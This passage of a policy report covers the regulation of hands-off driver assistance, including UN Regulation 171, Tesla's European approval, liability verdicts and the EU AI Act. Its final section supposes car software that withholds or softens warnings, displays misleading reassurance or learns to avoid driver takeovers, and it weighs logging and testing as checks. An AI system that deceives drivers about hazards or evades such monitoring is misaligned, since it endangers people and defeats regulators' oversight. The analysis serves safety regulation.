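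The second (02) series extends such manoeuvres to other roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, also lists stronger monitoring and warnings for disengaged drivers. The committee that votes on UN regulations adopted the series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The first global rules for fully automated driving were approved at the same session. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents them as a way to avoid a patchwork of national rules.

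The 02 series is not yet in force. A status report of 17 November, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives 28 January 2027 as the likely date of entry into force for most of the pending amendments. That date is consistent with a June vote followed by six months for objections.

Norway's delegate had stated reservations in January, when the forum's working party on automated vehicles discussed the draft. He welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought that the new hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds new uses and does not fix safety deficiencies in the last one. This explains why the rules change so often, but it provides none of the evidence that China requested. The exchange appears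 in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, objects more strongly. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that drivers become less attentive as automation improves, although they remain fully responsible and may have only a split second to intervene. ETSC adds that a camera can't tell whether someone facing the road is thinking about it. The regulation's introduction also acknowledges that monitoring can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

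The best argument for the changes is that these systems were already reaching the road without them. According to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, BMW has approval for hands-free motorway driving with automated lane changes, and Ford obtained approval for BlueCruise through an EU exemption for new technology. A common rule at least requires every carmaker to pass the same tests and report the same data. Watching a driver's eyes may also be a better check than sensing a hand on the wheel. These are good reasons to regulate hands-off driving, but they don't show that allowing more of it makes roads safer. The comparison of crash rates for IIHS found no safety benefit from earlier Level 2 systems.

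### Tesla's approval in Europe

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW gave provisional type approval to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). Drivers using the system may take their hands off the wheel if they watch the road and can take over immediately. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, but other EU countries could choose to recognise it.

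RDW based its decision on more than 1,000 test runs of its own and on data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. At first it called the system safer than other driver assistance, but by June its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* described the system as "at least as safe". RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval without any "relevant incidents", a term it did not define.

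That record is too short to show much about deaths. At about five deaths per billion kilometres, close to the Dutch rate, ordinary driving would cause an average of 0.12 deaths over 24 million kilometres. A system twice as dangerous would probably still have caused none. RDW has asked Tesla for monthly reports instead of the usual annual ones, so the evidence will grow. But much of it may stay private, because RDW treats some of what carmakers submit as commercially sensitive.

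ETSC sent RDW nine questions within a week of the approval (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). They include how the car responds to a driver holding a phone, how hands-off driving affects reaction times, and how RDW assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. The last question is especially important because IIHS's volunteers quickly became more distracted while using Pilot Assist.

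EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. A committee of member states held no vote at two earlier meetings, and the European Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December, according to *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (The Star, 2026). By then, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands in approving Tesla's system, the largest of them Italy. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Commission wants further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

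Tesla has already tightened driver monitoring, renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, and reduced how far above the speed limit drivers can set it, from 50% to 10%. Even 10% is hard to reconcile with Regulation 171, whose original text forbids a default setting above the limit (clause 5.3.7.4.9). Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology* (2026) reports that on 4 December France's transport minister announced that France, previously one of the system's most vocal critics, would vote to authorise the system. A rejection on 15 December would cancel the national approvals, including the Dutch one.

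### The United States, Britain and China

US law relies on crash reports and recalls. Federal safety standards don't set warning times for Level 2 systems as Regulation 171 does, but the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act lets NHTSA order a recall for a safety defect even if the car meets every standard. A recall can address problems that regulators did not anticipate, though usually only after people have been driving the cars for some time.

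The US crash-reporting rule also applies if the system was on within 30 seconds before the impact, while clause 7.2.1 of Regulation 171 requires it to have been on at the impact or in the five seconds before. If a confused driver switches off the automated steering and crashes eight seconds later, only the US rule would cover the crash. But Regulation 171 counts a system as "on" even while the driver overrides it, which avoids the argument over the word "engaged" that followed the crash in Katy.

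Both rules depend on the carmaker finding out about the crash, and ETSC complains that Europe has no central agency to investigate such crashes. Approval authorities can exchange incident reports through a shared database, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) describes guidance on using it. The guidance passed by 41 votes to none. The database doesn't provide an independent investigator like the NTSB or let the public see the reports.

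Under section 47 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving vehicle is not guilty of an offence for the way the vehicle drives itself. This protection does not cover Level 2 systems, and it ends if the car issues a takeover request and the person fails to take over in the time allowed. The Act also restricts certain terms to authorised vehicles (section 78) and makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself (section 79). The government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

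China has moved towards detailed rules for Level 2. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator required carmakers to file software updates before sending them to cars, and in April the ministry told them not to exaggerate what driver assistance can do. A draft mandatory standard published in September 2025 would require monitoring of drivers' hands and eyes. Chinese officials were still working on the standard in January 2026, when their delegate questioned the UN amendments. Tesla began sending its assisted driving software to some cars in China on 4 December.

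### What Europe's AI law leaves to vehicle rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 seems at first to cover software that influences a driver's beliefs. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether impairing that ability is the system's objective or only its effect. A display that hid an upcoming failure to keep the driver from taking over might well meet that description.

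But Article 2(2) largely exempts high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including cars. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to these systems, and they don't include the manipulation ban or the duty of human oversight in Article 14. Articles 107 and 109 require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including oversight, into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Read literally, Article 2(2) exempts the automation that steers the car but not necessarily a voice assistant that has no safety function. An assistant that talked a driver out of worrying about roadworks might or might not be exempt, and no court seems to have decided such a case.

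### Names, advertising and blame

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had broken state law, but delayed a 30-day suspension of its sales licence to give the company time to comply. In February 2026, the department announced that the suspension would not take effect because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. The marketing change could not correct beliefs that owners already had. Tesla has gone to court to overturn the finding.

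Civil courts can divide the blame for a crash between the driver and the carmaker. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automated speed control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

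In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible, citing Tesla's defective design and failure to warn. The jury valued the harm at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the judge refused Tesla's request to set aside the verdict or grant a new trial. An appeal could still change the result.

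The jury accepted that a carmaker can be partly responsible for the beliefs that led to a failed takeover, even when the driver is mostly to blame. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, and it can't separate the effect of Tesla's advertising from that of the car's design. Still, a $243 million judgment gives carmakers a stronger reason to correct drivers' false beliefs than most of the rules above do.

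The motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that, for Level 3 and above, the law should not make users responsible while the automation is driving. EU countries have to apply a new product liability directive from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume that a product was defective if the company doesn't disclose court-ordered evidence. An injured person may therefore have a better chance of learning why a car gave no warning.

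### Cars that adapt their messages to trust

None of these rules specifically limits a car that estimates its driver's trust and adapts its messages accordingly. Regulation 171 comes closest. It sets the latest time for each warning, so software could warn one driver after two seconds of looking away and a more trusted driver after five, but could not wait for ten. Messages must be unambiguous and encourage drivers to understand the system's capabilities. Carmakers must list and explain every message to the approval authority, but they do not have to disclose what the software is designed to achieve when it chooses among them.

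Suppose the software estimates a 30% chance that it will fail at the next roadworks. If the roadworks are beyond a limit the carmaker has declared, and the car detects this, it must notify the driver. If the carmaker has declared no such limit, the estimate triggers no specific duty, and the car could display "Roadworks detected, no action needed". An authority might object that the message is misleading, but only if it knew about the estimate.

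Regulators could require carmakers to disclose the software's objectives, including any penalty for takeovers. Disclosure would be cheap, and authorities could keep trade secrets confidential, as RDW already does. But software can also learn to avoid takeovers without an explicit penalty, so a truthful list of objectives could fail to reveal the problem.

Logs of withheld warnings would provide better evidence. The car would record its estimated chance of failure, the software version, and which message it gave, if any. At 100 bytes a second, an hour of driving would fill only 360 kilobytes. The bigger problems are that the log would intrude on privacy by containing guesses about a driver's state of mind, and that carmakers would be creating evidence for future lawsuits. A carmaker might respond by designing software that never calculates the estimate. Regulators could counter this by also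 requiring a short recording of the sensor data, though that would intrude further on privacy.

Existing law provides some basis for testing again after updates. Carmakers must notify the approval authority of changes to an approved type, and the authority decides whether the changes need new tests (clause 11.1). In May 2026, Britain proposed that carmakers also show at least every three years that their safety management still complies, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Neither is a test of how an update affects drivers. Detecting a fall in necessary takeovers from 90% to 80% takes about 400 drivers, as calculated earlier, so testing four updates a year would take about 1,600. The testing could also delay an update that fixes a hazard. Requiring it only when an update changes how or when the car warns its driver would be more practical. Software that keeps learning between updates would then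 need limits on what it can learn.

A fourth option is to let a car warn a slow or overconfident driver earlier than its approved standard, but never use an estimate of trust to delay or omit a warning. In the earlier example, the software could lower its threshold for a takeover request from 0.2 to 0.15, but not raise it to 0.4. Some drivers would get more unnecessary requests, and might start to ignore them if there were too many. But an authority could check the rule fairly easily by presenting the same hazard to the car several times, changing only the driver's recorded history, and seeing whether a trusting driver gets a later warning.
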